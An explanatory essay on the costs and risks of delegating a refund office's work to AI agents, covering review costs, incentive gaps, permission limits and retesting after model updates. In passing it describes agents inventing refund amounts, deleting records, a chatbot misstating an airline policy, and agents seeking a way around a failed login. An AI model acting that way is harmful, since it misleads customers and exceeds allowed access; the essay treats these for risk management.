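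Patwardhan and colleagues also estimate that asking GPT-5 to try again until the result is acceptable would make the work 1.39 times as fast. The estimate assumes that each new attempt is equally likely to succeed, which is untrue of an agent that always fails on the same tasks.

Reviewing only the actions that could do serious harm is usually cheaper than reviewing everything. If the refund office paid 50 cents to check each of the agent's refunds and caught 80% of all errors, review would cost $5,000 and the total would be $9,500, well above the clerks' $5,200. But if only 200 refunds a month involve deleting anything, and a person reviews each deletion for $1 and catches 90% of the wrong ones, the agent's total falls to $4,700.

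### Who pays for checking

The person who decides how carefully to check an AI system's work may not be the one who bears the loss from a missed error. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who can do a task, delegate it to an AI system and check the result, or delegate it without checking. In their illustrative example, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI system 65%. The worker gains 8 points from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 and loses 12.

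Suppose the task costs the worker 2 points of effort, and the worker is too bad at spotting the system's errors for checking to be worthwhile:

| | Worker's benefit | Employer's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Worker does the task | 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2 = 2.5 | 14 × 0.75 − 12 × 0.25 − 0.6 = 6.9 |
| Worker delegates without checking | 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1 | 14 × 0.65 − 12 × 0.35 = 4.9 |

The 0.6 is the employer's share of the worker's effort. The worker delegates because it saves effort, and the employer gets worse results, even though nobody in this model is lazy or fooled by the machine.

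In a mathematical model by Huang and colleagues, workers can also switch abruptly from doing every task to delegating every task after a small change in their own ability or the system's. For some workers, a better AI system leaves the employer worse off because those workers delegate too much. Real workers may behave differently, but an employer who relies on review should still pay for the time it takes and occasionally plant errors to see how many the reviewers catch.

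### Whether strange errors deserve extra weight

Suppose a clerk and an agent each underpay a customer by $40, the clerk by misreading a digit and the agent by inventing the amount. Some people would count the agent's error more heavily because a competent clerk would hardly ever make it.

An office's checks suit human errors, so they may miss more of an AI agent's plausible inventions. If reviewers catch 80% of misread digits but only 10% of inventions, 20 of every 100 misread amounts reach customers, compared with 90 of every 100 invented ones, so the inventions do four and a half times as much damage. Expected loss already includes this difference in the uncaught share, so giving inventions extra weight for this reason would count it twice.

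Blame is another reason. Rabanser and colleagues describe a man who bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral because Air Canada's chatbot had told him he could claim a discount afterwards. The airline refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay damages. An organisation can therefore be liable for its chatbot's errors, and it will get less sympathy for an error that no employee would make. If an invented amount leads to an average of $60 in complaints and lost business on top of the $40, the cost to enter in the formula is $100.

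People also often want machines to be safer than the people they replace, for good reasons. Customers rarely choose to take the risk, while the company that does choose it keeps the savings. Evidence about a new system's rare errors is usually limited, so a safety margin helps in case the estimated error rate is too low. A bizarre error, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police, can be a warning of others, so an office that sees one should test more widely and allow for errors it hasn't thought of.

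The opposing argument is that equal harm should count equally. The customer is $40 short whether the amount was misread or invented. If an office keeps its clerks only because the agent's errors are stranger, more customers will lose money, and those customers could fairly object.

Delay can do much more harm where lives are at stake. Suppose driverless cars could replace human drivers for 100 billion miles a year and halve the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Each year of waiting until they were ten times as safe as people would then mean about 545 more deaths. Supporters of the stricter standard could reply that one grotesque accident might lead to a ban and delay the technology even longer. That is possible, but they should give some evidence for this prediction about public reaction.

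In practice, giving extra weight to errors that people would hardly ever make changes the decision only when the expected losses are close. In the refund office, the agent's deletions are such an error. If the office can undo them, it would have to multiply their cost by more than 12 before it preferred the clerks. If it can't, the clerks are the better choice even with no extra weight. But if the agent deletes the records only once in a million refunds and the office has no undo, multiplying the cost by 1.35 is enough to favor the clerks.

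It is better to give equal harm equal weight and to enter weaker checks, blame and uncertainty as separate figures. People can then challenge each figure or replace it when they have better evidence. An organisation may still decide to meet a public demand for safer machines, but it should work out what the extra safety margin costs and who bears that cost.

### Choosing what to delegate

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists what a delegator should consider about a task, including how serious a failure would be, how long the task takes, and how difficult and expensive it is to check the result. A task is a good candidate for delegation if errors do little harm and are easy to catch, even if the agent fails fairly often. Princeton University researchers similarly distinguish agents whose work a person approves from agents whose output takes effect immediately. They point out that an agent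 with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it acts without a person's approval.

Settling permissions before estimating error rates makes sense, because removing a dangerous ability helps whatever the rate is. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes several strategies that don't require probabilities, including designs that fail safely and compartments that stop damage from spreading. In the refund office, the agent could work with a login that can't delete anything, a $500 limit on each refund and a daily limit on the total. The daily limit would also cap the losses from a common-cause error.

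Instructions are a poor substitute for these limits. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports that safety instructions typically reduced unsafe behaviour by only 5–10%. If a new instruction cut the refund agent's deletions by 10%, the agent's expected loss would fall from $22,500 to $20,500.

The office can then choose one of four options for each part of the job:

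| Decision | When it makes sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate | The worst error is cheap or reversible, and the agent's total cost is lower than people's | Refunds under $500, with an undo and a daily limit |
| Delegate with review | Reviewers can catch the expensive errors for less than those errors would cost | Larger refunds, or claims based on blurred receipts |
| Restrict permissions | A severe error requires an ability that the task rarely needs | The agent requests a deletion, and a person carries it out |
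| Refuse | Nobody can block, undo or reliably catch a severe error, and its rate is too high or unknown | Clearing old payment records that have no backup |

The same office might use all four. It could also refuse to delegate for now and reconsider once it has a backup, since the backup would limit the damage from the worst error. A task is also a bad candidate for delegation if reviewing and repairing the agent's work takes longer than doing the task yourself, as it did with GPT-4o on GDPval.

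When the office compares the agent with its clerks, it should give both the same safeguards, since a login that can't delete records would also stop a careless clerk from deleting them.

### What to recheck when the model changes

A decision to delegate applies only to the setup that the office tested. Researchers at Princeton University recommend retesting regularly, because developers update their models often and a newer model is not always more reliable.

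A higher success rate isn't enough to approve the new model. Suppose it halves the refund agent's minor errors and wrong amounts again, saving $1,250 a month, but deletes the records once in 50,000 refunds instead of once in 100,000. The office would see fewer errors in almost every month, while its expected loss rose by $18,750. Before switching, it should check:

- the rate of each class of error on a fixed set of cases, including past failures, very easy items and documents that are hard to read
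- what the agent does in a test system when a login or tool fails, and whether it stops, invents a result or looks for a way around
- which tools, files and passwords the agent can reach, since a harness update may have added some
- whether the agent's stated confidence still separates good work from bad, if reviewers check only the results it is unsure about
- how long review takes and how many planted errors the reviewers catch.

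Reviewers may also need new instructions when an office changes models. In AutoBuddy, Claude Opus 5.5 paused to ask far less often than GPT-6.1 Sol, so an office that switched from Sol to Opus would need reviewers to check whether the new agent was guessing where the old one would have asked.

The new model should start with a small share of the work, under the same limits the old one had at first. Some services update a model without changing its name, so the office should also run its fixed set of cases every month. If nobody has time to repeat the tests, the office can keep the old model for as long as the developer offers it, or have a person approve the new model's refunds until someone has repeated the tests.
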